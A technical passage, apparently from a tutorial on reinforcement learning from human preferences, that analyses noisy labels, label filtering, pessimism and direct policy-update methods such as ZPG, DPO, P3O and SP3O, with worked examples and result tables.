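Limiting the update reduces the damage from a bad estimate, but the designer can also make the estimate less sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose a rater forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model and then presses the wrong key with probability f. If the model gives the first clip a probability p, the recorded answer can favour it in two ways. Either the rater preferred it and pressed the right key, or the rater preferred the other clip and made a mistake. The probability of recording the first clip is therefore

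q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

The corrected fit uses q in place of p and maximises the sum of y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), where y is 1 if the recorded answer favours the first clip and 0 otherwise. Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% random answers, which gives the same formula with f = 0.05, since half of random answers are right.

The correction mostly affects surprising labels. Suppose the model puts the second clip 4 units ahead, but the label marks the first as preferred. In the ordinary fit, this label pulls on the estimated gap with a strength of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With f = 0.1, the pull drops to 0.12, because an accidental wrong answer is now the more likely explanation.

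*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another correction, for a method without a reward model, but the algebra also works for fitting a reward. If L is the loss for the recorded answer and L′ the loss for the opposite answer, it uses

((1 − f)L − fL′) / (1 − 2f)

Averaged over possible mistakes, this equals the loss on the correct label. But with few labels, a flexible model can make −L′ arbitrarily negative by predicting ever larger gaps, so the formula favors overconfidence. The corrected likelihood doesn't have this problem.

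Both formulas require a value for f, which is easy to get wrong. The guide suggests that 5–20% covers most real annotation. However, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. These figures aren't estimates of f, and setting f to 60% would train the robot to do the opposite of what people chose. The figures include indecision about near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry model already covers. When Aouad and colleagues drew answers from that model, 33.6% contradicted the true reward without any mistaken key presses. The figures may also include cases where people wanted something that the written reward doesn't measure.

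A better way to estimate f is to include some pairs with obvious answers and count the mistakes.

### Filtering out suspicious labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the method that Li and colleagues tested against several kinds of error, doesn't require a known error rate. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a label that still has a high loss is suspect.

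Their threshold comes from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most ℓ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ℓ). The wrong answer then gets at most 1 − exp(−ℓ), which is roughly ℓ when ℓ is small, so its loss is at least about −log ℓ. RIME keeps a label if its loss is below

−log ℓ + ℓ/2 + b · s

where ℓ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter lenient early on, when unfamiliar behaviour can give correct labels a high loss. With ℓ = 0.2 and s = 0.5, RIME at first keeps any label to which the model gives a probability above 4%, and later only those above 11%. It reverses a label if the model gives it less than one chance in a thousand, and ignores the labels in between.

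A filter that depends on the reward model works badly while that model is still random, so RIME gives the model a *warm start*. During the exploration period before labelling, RIME trains the reward model to predict the bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It then keeps the policy, the Q-function and the reward model when labelling begins. PEBBLE keeps only the policy, which can quickly lose what it learned while exploring when it is trained with a new Q-function and a reward fitted to noisy labels.

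The table shows average returns for the Walker and success rates for a robot arm pressing a button, each over five runs. Both tasks had twice as many labels at the higher error rate.

| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| With warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| With filtering and reversal only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
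| RIME, all parts | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

Without the warm start, the filter did little on the Walker, which had 500 or 1,000 labels, but helped a lot on the button task, which had 10,000 or 20,000. Extra labels mattered about as much as the method did. With 500 labels, 30% of them wrong, RIME's return on the Walker was only 493. A simpler rule that ignored up to 30% of the labels with the highest loss also did well on the button task, reaching 74%.

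Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of the students' answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. After 100 labels, the robot trained with RIME did several backflips in a row and performed much better than the one trained with PEBBLE.

The noise study by Li and colleagues is a reason not to rely on filters like RIME's. Besides random errors, they tested reversing the labels whose reversed versions RIME's reward model would rate as most likely. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME's return on the four-legged robot fell to 85, compared with 313 for random errors. On the Walker, RIME did better with these errors than with random ones (550 against 363), so the effect depends on the task. Such filters also tend to miss the mistakes people make when two trajectories are nearly tied.

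Filters can also reject correct labels. If the reward model wrongly scores lunging 3 units above walking, it assigns a probability of 5% to an honest answer in favour of walking, and the stricter threshold in the example above would discard that answer. If the lead were 7 units, RIME would reverse the label and make the error worse. Asking a second person about suspicious labels takes a little more effort, but it can reveal whether the rater or the reward model is wrong. It is also worth checking that filtering improves results on the task at hand.

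### Caution about poorly covered behaviour

Even if every label is right, the reward model has to guess about behaviour that few labels cover. *Pessimism* means ranking policies by a cautious estimate of their return instead of the best guess. Zhu and colleagues used it to fix the problem described earlier, in which always choosing the highest estimate fails however many labels the designer collects. In the linear model, their cautious estimate is

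ŵ · (μ − v) − b √((μ − v)ᵀ V⁻¹ (μ − v))

Here ŵ holds the estimated weights, μ is the policy's average total for each feature, V measures how well the labels cover each direction, and the constant b sets the degree of caution. Labels give information only about differences, so without the baseline v the formula would penalise a policy for features that all the options share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline.

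Suppose the labels cover distance ten times as well as uprightness, so V = diag(10, 1). Both estimated weights and b are 1. Compared with the baseline of shuffling, running adds 2 units of distance and hopping adds 2.5 units of uprightness.

| Gait | Estimated gain over shuffling | Deduction for uncertainty | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Hopping | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

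Hopping scores higher on the best guess, but running scores higher on the cautious estimate because its gain has much better support. When the policy is chosen by the cautious estimate, its shortfall depends on how well the labels cover the best policy, not on their coverage of other behaviour. The cautious estimate is impractical to calculate for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover.

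Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the guarantee to long tasks in which the agent learns only from recorded trajectories and comparisons between them. In each round, their algorithm looks for a reward and a value function that fit the data but make the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. It then applies the exponential update to those cautious values. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random. Apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the expected shortfall is at most about

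H² √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and n is the number of labelled pairs. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the recordings contain it. If the best policy always takes a step that appears in 1% of the recordings, C is at least 100, and the same guarantee needs 100 times as many labels as with perfect coverage.

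They also calculate how much more data is needed when only whole trajectories are judged. If each trajectory comes with a noisy score for its total return, the number of trajectories needed grows with H⁴, where H is the trajectory length, and no algorithm can do better. When the agent sees a reward at every step, the known lower limit grows with H³. For comparisons, they prove only that H⁴ is enough, and the omitted constants depend on the range of possible returns. Those constants are probably large for long trajectories, because comparing trajectories with very unequal returns reveals little. The result is theoretical, but it supports the case for comparing short clips.

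Pessimism makes sense once labelling is over. While labelling continues, avoiding poorly covered behaviour means never finding out whether hopping is better than running. Zhu and colleagues point out that the uncertainty term can also guide the choice of new pairs, much as in D-optimal design. A designer can therefore use a policy that explores to generate pairs, and choose the final policy pessimistically.

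### Labels on segments, rewards on steps

A person judges a whole segment, but most algorithms use the reward model to score single steps. The label depends only on the sum of the step rewards, so it can't show how much each step contributed. Suppose the Walker bends its knee and then pushes off, and the two steps are worth 2 units in total. The reward model could give each step 1 unit, or give the knee bend 4 and the push-off −2. Both versions predict the same answers as long as the two steps always occur together.

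As long as the Walker both bends its knee and pushes off, its total return is also the same. But a policy trained for high reward may learn to keep bending the knee without pushing off. Comparing segments that contain only one of the two movements would correct this, if such segments exist.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid scoring single steps during the policy update. Their method learns from recorded segments in three stages:

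1. Fit an advantage function to the labels, so that the segment with the larger total advantage is more likely to win.
2. Give each recorded segment the weight exp(A/λ), where A is its total advantage.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting every action in a segment according to that segment's weight.

The weights come from the same derivation as the exponential policy update, with whole segments in place of actions and 1/λ in place of η. To choose λ, PAWS uses the *effective sample size*:

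(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For three segments with advantages of 0, 1 and 2, the effective sample size is about 2.0 when λ = 1 and 2.9 when λ = 5. A small λ makes the policy imitate only the few segments with the highest advantages, while a large λ makes it imitate all of them almost equally. The designer sets the effective sample size as a share of the data, which is easier to interpret than a KL limit.

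The tests used ten robot-arm tasks, with recordings from four policies of different quality. The first two rows of the table use the same simple network for the advantage function, so they show the effect of updating on segments.

| Method | Average success, 50 labels | Average success, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |
| The same advantage function, used on single steps | 40% | 67% |
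| Best earlier method | 50% | 74% |
| Imitating all the recordings | 46% | 57% |

Updating on segments added 11 percentage points at both budgets, although PAWS barely beat the best earlier method with 50 labels. When Taranovic and colleagues trained another version of the advantage function on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments used in the policy update, success fell from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at eight. In tests on three of the tasks, an effective sample size of 10% of the data worked best with 500 labels, but with 50 labels the policy did better when it stayed closer to the recordings. This agrees with Aouad and colleagues' calculation that more labels justify larger changes.

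In a small test, ten people each labelled 50 pairs per task. PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. On a button task, the difference was only one or two percentage points.

The recordings suited PAWS because each segment came from a single policy, so its steps were usually all fairly good or all fairly poor. But if a Walker takes three excellent strides and then falls, PAWS gives the strides the same low weight as the fall. PAWS also learned from a fixed set of recordings, so these tests don't show how it would perform when each update changes what people see next. PEBBLE's success with 1,400 labels suggests that scoring single steps can work well with plenty of labels on varied, recent behaviour.

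## Updating the policy directly from comparisons

The designer can also update the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model and its errors. Suppose people compare runs of the current Walker with runs of a slightly altered one. If they prefer the altered Walker, the designer changes the policy in the direction of the alteration, and if they prefer the original, in the opposite direction.

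### One update of ZPG

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, turned this idea into a method called ZPG. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates a slope by comparing two points, without calculating any derivatives. Let θ be the list of the policy's d parameters and J(θ) its expected return. Each update has six steps:

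1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of parameters.
2. Build an altered policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is the size of the alteration.
3. Run both policies N times and pair each run of one with a run of the other.
4. Collect M repeat labels on each pair and record the share p of people who prefer the altered policy's run.
5. Convert each share into a return gap by inverting the link function, which for the Bradley–Terry model gives log(p / (1 − p)). Average the N gaps.
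6. Add α · (d/μ) · (average gap) · v to θ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose the policy has 100 parameters, μ is 0.5 and the average gap is 0.2. The return then rises by about 0.4 per unit of movement along v, and the estimated gradient is 100 × 0.4 = 40 times v. With α = 0.01, the policy moves 0.4 units along v. A gap of −0.2 would move it the same distance in the opposite direction, so a harmful alteration is as informative as a helpful one.

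The factor d/μ follows from a short calculation. For a small alteration,

J(θ + μv) − J(θ) ≈ μ (∇J · v)

where ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. Dividing by μ leaves the slope along v. A random direction captures only part of the gradient, and averaging (∇J · v)v over all directions gives ∇J/d. Multiplying by d restores the full length.

### How large the alteration should be

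If the alteration size μ is too small, the two Walkers behave almost identically and people split almost evenly between them. If μ is too large, the difference between the Walkers is a poor measure of the slope at the current policy. Suppose an alteration of size μ changes the Walker's return by μ − μ²/2, so the true slope at the current policy is 1. Suppose also that the runs are deterministic and 100 people label a single pair.

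| μ | Return gap | P(altered Walker preferred) | Slope with unlimited labels | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.593 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.182 | −0.50 | 0.09 |

At μ = 0.01, dividing by μ magnifies a modest error in the gap, giving the slope estimate a standard error 20 times the true slope. ZPG would move in the right direction only 52% of the time, compared with 97% at μ = 0.5. At μ = 3, the labels are clear, but the altered Walker has overshot the best point so far that it is worse than the original, so ZPG would move away from an improvement.

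With 10,000 labels, the standard errors are ten times smaller and the best size in the table drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Zhang and Ying's theory has the same pattern, with μ² proportional to the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN), where H is the number of steps in a run. When 1/√M is larger, collecting 16 times as many repeat labels halves the best μ. Zeroth-order methods that observe exact values can use a tiny alteration, but here the error from the labels grows with d/μ.

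### When all the raters agree

Inverting the link function fails when the vote is unanimous. Suppose each of five people prefers the altered Walker with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a return gap of 2.2. All five choose it 59% of the time. When they do, the observed share is 1, and the formula estimates the gap as log(1/0), which is infinite.

ZPG therefore replaces any share below Δ with Δ and any share above 1 − Δ with 1 − Δ, where Δ is the probability of preferring the worse run when the gap is as large as possible. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the largest possible gap is H, so a unanimous vote counts as a gap of H. This keeps the update finite but can greatly overestimate the gap when there are few labels. If runs last 20 steps, five matching labels count as a gap of 20, and the average estimate for the pair above is about 12.3, while the true gap is about 2.2.

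A standard correction in statistics adds half a vote to each side before taking the logarithm. Five matching labels then give log(5.5/0.5), or 2.4, and the average estimate is 1.8, which is slightly too low but much closer. More labels also help, unless one side is far better. At a gap of 10, even 1,000 people would all agree 96% of the time.

### What the convergence bound requires

Zhang and Ying prove a bound on the squared length of the gradient at a policy picked at random from those visited in training. On average, it is at most a constant times

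Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where T is the number of updates. A gradient near zero means that no small change would improve the policy much. It doesn't mean that the policy is good, because a Walker with the best possible shuffle also has a gradient near zero.

Their test used a map of 25 squares with four possible moves on each, so the policy had d = 100 parameters, and runs lasted H = 20 steps. Ignoring constants, each term has a separate cause and a separate cost:

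- Hd/T comes from trying one random direction at a time. It falls to 1 after 2,000 updates.
- d²√(log M)/√M comes from errors in the vote shares, which the inverted link function turns into a systematic error in the gap. Even without the logarithm, it falls below 1 only when M exceeds 10⁸ labels per pair.
- Hd√d/√N comes from luck in the runs. It falls to 1 at 400 million pairs per update.

These requirements grow quickly with network size. For a HalfCheetah policy with two layers of 64 units, which has about 5,700 parameters, the second term would require about 10¹⁵ labels per pair.

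The bound is for the worst case. In the experiment, ZPG learned well with N = 1,000 pairs and M = 1,000 labels on each, though this still required a million labels for every update.

### Keeping only the direction

ZPG inverts the link function, so that function has to be known. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) remove this requirement by using only the direction of the preference. Their second method alters the policy in the same way, takes a majority vote over N pairs, and moves the parameters by αv if the altered policy wins and by −αv if it loses. The step length doesn't depend on how large the win was, so α has to shrink during training for the policy to settle.

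The bound for this method shows the trade-off in μ more plainly. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average length of the gradient is at most

√(Hd/T) + (A + ε)/μ + μd

Here A is roughly the smallest gap that a majority of N votes can detect, and ε is the smallest difference in expected return that reliably shows up in people's choices despite luck in the runs. With 800 votes under the Bradley–Terry model, A is about 0.2. If d = 100 and luck plays no part, the best μ is about 0.045. Making μ ten times smaller or larger multiplies the sum of the last two terms by about five.

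They tested both methods on two simulated robots that had first learned to imitate an expert. Each method ran one pair of trajectories between updates. The teacher's answers followed either the logistic curve, which ZPG assumed, or a straight line. The table shows final returns, averaged over 50 training runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
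|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Keep whichever policy wins | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG lost more than Sign-SZPO when its assumed link function was wrong, though it still learned well. Zhang and Ying's explanation is that ZPG took steps of the wrong length in the right direction. Their description suggests that each pair received a single label. If so, every vote was unanimous, and after trimming, ZPG's estimated gap always had the same size and only its sign varied. That makes ZPG a sign method too, so the difference in performance must come mostly from step sizes.

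Wang, Wang and Johanssson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analyse a similar method in which each policy is run once and the better outcome wins. They prove that the average length of the gradient after T updates is at most a constant times

1/√T + σ + σ_f

where σ measures how much the gradient varies from run to run and σ_f how much the outcome does. More updates shrink the first term, but the other two remain as a floor. The detailed inequality also divides σ_f by the size of the alteration and includes a term that grows with that size, so neither a tiny nor a huge alteration helps.

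The floor may come partly from the way the proof works. If luck is equally likely to help or hurt by any given amount, each label is still more likely to favour the policy with the higher average, and enough labels with shrinking steps should find the right direction. But if luck is lopsided, the policy that wins more often can have the lower average, and more updates won't correct that. The paper's simulations tested only a controller with one adjustable number, and that number did approach its best value.

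### Raising the probability of the preferred run

Random alterations test one direction at a time, which is slow in a network with thousands of parameters. But the designer knows the probability the policy gives each action, and can calculate how each parameter affects it. The remaining methods use this information.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, starts from the exponential update in the previous section. If the best policy π is proportional to the reference policy π_ref times exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty, then the reward of a response y is

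r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

As *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) explains, DPO needs people to compare two responses to the same instruction. The constant is then the same for both and cancels. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]))

DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as likely as possible under this formula, so it doesn't require a separate reward model. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Unanimous labels are a problem here too, because the fit keeps improving as the odds grow without limit.

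The original version trains on a fixed set of labels. *Online DPO* generates new pairs from the current policy, collects labels on them, takes a few training steps and repeats. This keeps the labels relevant to the policy's current behavior.

### Why luck breaks the derivation

The derivation of DPO works for a language model, whose next state is the text so far plus the word it just chose, but fails for a robot, whose next state also depends on things outside its control, such as a slippery floor.

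In a task with many steps, the best policy satisfies

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the best achievable value from state s, with the KL penalty included, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first. If actions have predictable results, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V of the next state. Adding up the equation over a whole run makes all the V terms cancel except the first, and leaves the run's return minus V(start). Two runs from the same start therefore differ by exactly their return gap, as DPO requires.

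If results are random, Q(s, a) contains the average of V over the states that might come next, while the run continues from only one of them. The sum becomes

return − V(start) − luck

where luck is the total amount by which the states that the robot reached were better than average. People see the return with the luck included, but no setting of the action probabilities can represent luck.

Suppose one action always returns 0, and another returns 5 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Raters prefer the second action 99.3% of the time when it returns 5 and 4.7% of the time when it returns −3, or 52% overall. DPO treats this as a reward gap of 0.08 instead of 1, so it shifts the policy towards the better action far too little. ZPG inverts the link function for each pair before averaging, which gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1. But ZPG needs enough repeat labels on each pair to measure both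 gaps.

Zhang and Ying tested this weakness on a map. On average, half the squares carried a random reward or penalty, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The table shows the return of the final policy for three kinds of labels. The *Weibull* link function depends on which run people see first.

| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 labels per pair | Weibull, 1,000 per pair | Weibull, 100 per pair |
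|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG altering a few parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO on a fixed set | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

DPO on a fixed set did very badly, but online DPO came within about 12% of ZPG in the first column, so most of the failure seems to come from old data and a poor reference policy, and relatively little of it from the broken derivation. ZPG's returns fluctuated more during training than the other methods' returns, and they fluctuated even more with fewer labels. Zhang and Ying attribute this partly to ZPG's updates having no KL penalty.

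Online DPO did much worse in the later robot tests, which used one pair per update. With the logistic teacher, it scored 537 on HalfCheetah and 1,250 on Hopper, less than half of what ZPG or Sign-SZPO scored. Those robots move almost without randomness, so chance can't explain the difference.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adapts DPO to robots in another way. It assumes that people compare two actions in the same state by regret, as in the model from Knox's group. Regret already averages over everything the environment might do, so chance outcomes no longer invalidate DPO's derivation. Labelling single actions is laborious, so the method uses labels on whole runs and assumes that each action in the preferred run is probably better than the action at the same moment in the other run. If a Walker stumbles early but recovers and its run is preferred, the method will reinforce the stumble.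 In tests on long manipulation tasks, a version designed to resist wrong labels still did well when 30% of the labels were corrupted.

### From whole responses to short clips

P3O, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, goes back to the ordinary policy gradient. That gradient weights each response by its reward minus a baseline, and PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline. P3O uses the reward of another response to the same prompt instead. Averaging over both orders gives an update in the direction of

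½ (r₁ − r₂) ∇ log(π(y₁) / π(y₂))

A bonus shared by every response to a prompt therefore cancels immediately, but in PPO it cancels only after the baseline network has learned it.

In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, on a summarisation task, online DPO reached the same reward as P3O with a KL about 25% higher. On a question-answering task, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. But P3O took its reward gaps from a trained reward model, so these tests don't show how well it works on labels alone.

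SP3O (Assmus and colleagues, August 2026) uses votes instead of a reward model and short clips instead of whole responses. It converts the votes on each pair of clips into an estimated return gap D exactly as ZPG does, and it has the same weakness when everyone agrees, which happens 40% of the time in a group of 50 people when the gap is 4.

The clips come from a reference policy π_ref, the policy at the start of each round. SP3O makes several updates from the same labels, so it has to correct for how the policy has changed since. It multiplies D by an *importance weight*

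w = product over all steps of [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_ref(a₁|s₁)] × [π_prev(a₂|s₂) / π_ref(a₂|s₂)]

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two clips, π_new is the policy being updated and π_prev is the policy before this update. The weight is large if the newer policies would produce these clips more often than the reference did. The probabilities of what the environment does are the same under every policy, so they cancel, and the correction remains valid when results are random.

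At the first update, all the ratios are 1. If the first clip leads by D = 2, SP3O makes that clip's actions more likely. It also uses each pair in reverse order, with D = −2, which makes the second clip's actions less likely. Assmus and colleagues prove that the resulting update is proportional to the true gradient if people correctly judge what would happen after each clip ends.

### Why clipping barely limits the weight

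To keep updates stable, SP3O borrows clipping from PPO. For each pair, it maximises

min(D · w, D · w_clip)

where w_clip is the same product with every single ratio limited to between 1 − c and 1 + c. The published experiments used c = 0.2, so each ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

This limit is tight for one action but very loose for the product over many actions. Two 50-step clips contain 100 actions, so the product can range from 0.8¹⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, to 1.2¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁷. With five-step clips, the upper limit is only about 6. If the policies have raised the probability of every action by just 2%, a pair of 50-step clips gets a weight of about 7, so it counts about as much as seven pairs whose probabilities haven't changed.

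The weight on a clip that lost has no upper limit. When D is negative, the minimum selects the more negative of the two products, so clipping can't reduce the weight.

The preferred version of P3O clips the two responses jointly, which Wu and colleagues found more stable than clipping each one separately. Joint clipping removes the incentive to change the ratio of the responses' probabilities by more than a fixed factor, however long the responses are. For c = 0.2, that factor would be about 1.22.

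SP3O also restrains its updates by rescaling the estimated gaps to a standard deviation of 1, capping the length of each gradient, and making only five passes over each set of labels. These restraints probably explain why the weights didn't ruin training. In the robot tests, clipping worked better than a KL penalty or no restraint on two robots and about equally well on the third.

### Equal viewing time and unequal labels

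Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO, P3O and ZPG on a four-legged robot, HalfCheetah and a swimming robot, with 100 training runs for each setting. Every method collected ten trajectories before each update. With the longest trajectories, SP3O did best on all three robots for at least one of the three clip lengths tried. Its advantage generally grew as trajectories became longer. On the swimmer, for instance, SP3O's average reward per step rose with trajectory length, while the other three methods got worse.

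As in the test of clip lengths, the experiment gave each method the same viewing time, so SP3O got many more labels than P3O and online DPO. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if each run lasts 1,000 steps, watching those pairs takes as long as watching 900 pairs of 50-step clips. The table counts 50 labels for every pair.

| Method | Steps in each clip or run | Pairs per update | Labels per update |
|---|---|---|---|
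| SP3O | 5 | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| SP3O | 20 | 2,250 | 112,500 |
| SP3O | 50 | 900 | 45,000 |
| P3O and online DPO | 1,000 | 45 | 2,250 |
| ZPG | 1,000 | 25 | 1,250 |

Even with its longest clips, SP3O used 20 times as many labels as P3O and 36 times as many as ZPG. At four seconds per answer, 45,000 labels would take 50 hours, and training used 100 updates. The results support using short clips when viewing time is the main constraint, but they don't show that SP3O would perform best with the same number of labels.

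In the language-model test, a program rather than people scored toxicity. SP3O and P3O reduced toxicity about equally well for a given KL, and SP3O did better than online DPO. When the maximum response length was raised from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O improved in fewer steps while the other two slowed down. Longer responses contain more sentences, so SP3O again had more labels.

### Winning more often and earning less

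The language-model test also simplified SP3O by setting every estimated gap to +1 or −1. The method then increases how often the policy wins, which isn't always the same as increasing its average reward.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two actions. A cautious step always returns 0. A leap returns 1 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the Walker falls and breaks, and the return is −20.

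| Action | Share of comparisons won | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious step | 10% | 0 |
| Leap | 90% | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |

An update that counts wins makes leaping more common and lowers the average return. If raters never err, nobody can detect this mistake from the labels alone. Every label would be the same if the penalty for a fall were 2 instead of 20, even though leaping would then be the better choice, with an average return of 0.7.

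Noisy labels carry some information about the size of the gap, because people disagree less as it grows. ZPG and SP3O can recover this information from repeat labels, but votes on a rare disaster are unanimous, and the estimated gap then depends on how the method adjusts a unanimous vote. If 1,000 people compare a fall with a cautious step, all of them will choose the cautious step. ZPG's trimming for 20-step runs turns this vote into a gap of −20, which gives the correct estimated average of −1.1 for leaping. Adding half a vote to each side instead gives a gap of −7.6 and an estimated average of +0.14, so the policy learns to leap.

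Access to the rewards doesn't always prevent this. Yu also tested GRPO, a common method in language-model training, which scores several attempts and divides each one's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. GRPO picked the action with the lower average reward in all 20 runs, but picked the correct action when the division was removed.

The designer can also show several runs on each side, since Sign-SZPO's theory allows people to compare batches of runs by their average return. A batch of seven leaps contains at least one fall 52% of the time, and one fall pulls the batch's average below zero. In a batch of ten, this happens 65% of the time, so cautious steps win most comparisons. But people then have to watch many runs and give a single fall its proper weight.

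### The same labels with and without a reward model

In the Sign-SZPO experiment, robots trained with a reward model ended up performing worse than they had with their starting policies. However, the test was difficult for reward models because they had to learn alongside the policy, from one new trajectory pair per update.

Yu compared the two approaches more fairly by giving both the same labels. The direct method starts eight runs from the same state. At each step, a program compares every pair of runs still going by what happened from that step on. An action's advantage is the number of comparisons its run wins minus the number it loses, divided by the number of opponents. A PPO-style update then makes actions with positive advantages more likely. A second version trains a critic on the same labels to predict each result from the two states alone, and subtracts the prediction from the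 result, so that an action gets no credit for its run already being in a better state.

The table shows final returns over ten training runs. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the reward model could reproduce.

| Task | Direct | Direct, with critic | Reward model with PPO | Comparisons reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
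| Moon landing | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

Neither approach was best on every task. The reward model did well on HalfCheetah, where a sum of step rewards could explain nearly all the comparisons, but it was significantly worse on moon landing, where such a sum explained only 70%. A designer can check this share on held-out labels before deciding whether to use a reward model. Ordinary PPO with the true reward reached a return of 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice that of the best direct method.

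Wrong labels hurt the simple direct method only when they affected clear comparisons. When about a quarter of the moon-landing labels were wrong at random, the simple method's return fell from 262 to 70, while the version with a critic stayed at 259. When the errors were mostly on near-ties, even the simple method kept a return of 258.

Yu also let a language model judge a moon-landing task that required finishing on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of the relevant pairs. In the first attempt, the lander still crashed in every episode, because nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes and the written descriptions omitted the lander's speed. With better descriptions, at least 97% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. However, only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the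 labels were error-free.

All these direct methods need many labels. In Yu's setup, comparing every pair at every step takes up to 28,672 labels per update, which adds up to over ten million for HalfCheetah, although the version without a critic needed only a tenth of them. In the SP3O experiments, even P3O and online DPO used 225,000 labels over 100 updates, more than 300 times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used to train a reward model for the Walker. ZPG uses each label for only one update, because the label measures the difference between two policies that training then moves on from. Zhang and Ying suggest carrying part of each update over to the next so that old labels still influence training. Assmus and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI judges or a model that predicts their preferences.

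## Dividing the labelling budget and testing against random pairs

With a fixed number of labels, the designer can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. The designer also has to decide whether choosing pairs carefully is worth the extra effort, since picking them at random takes almost none.

### A thousand labels for one decision

Suppose the designer has 1,000 labels to find out whether a new policy for the Walker is better than the old one. Each pair shows one run of each policy. The new policy's return is 0.2 higher on average, but the gap varies randomly from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. Even raters who made no mistakes would therefore prefer the old policy's run in 42% of pairs.

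The designer counts the share of labels that favour the new policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share is 54.1% on average. If each pair gets m labels, there are 1,000/m pairs, and the variance of the observed share is

(V + W/m) / (1,000/m) = (mV + W) / 1,000

V is the variance, from pair to pair, of the probability p that a rater prefers the new policy's run. W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness in a single answer. Here V is about 0.043 and W is about 0.205. Labelling the same pairs again averages out only the randomness in the answers, while labelling new pairs also averages out chance differences between runs.

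| Pairs | Labels per pair | Standard error of the share | Distance from 50%, in standard errors | Chance that the new policy wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.6 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 2 | 1.7 points | 2.4 | 99% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 points | 2.0 | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points | 1.6 | 95% |
| 20 | 50 | 4.9 points | 0.85 | 80% |

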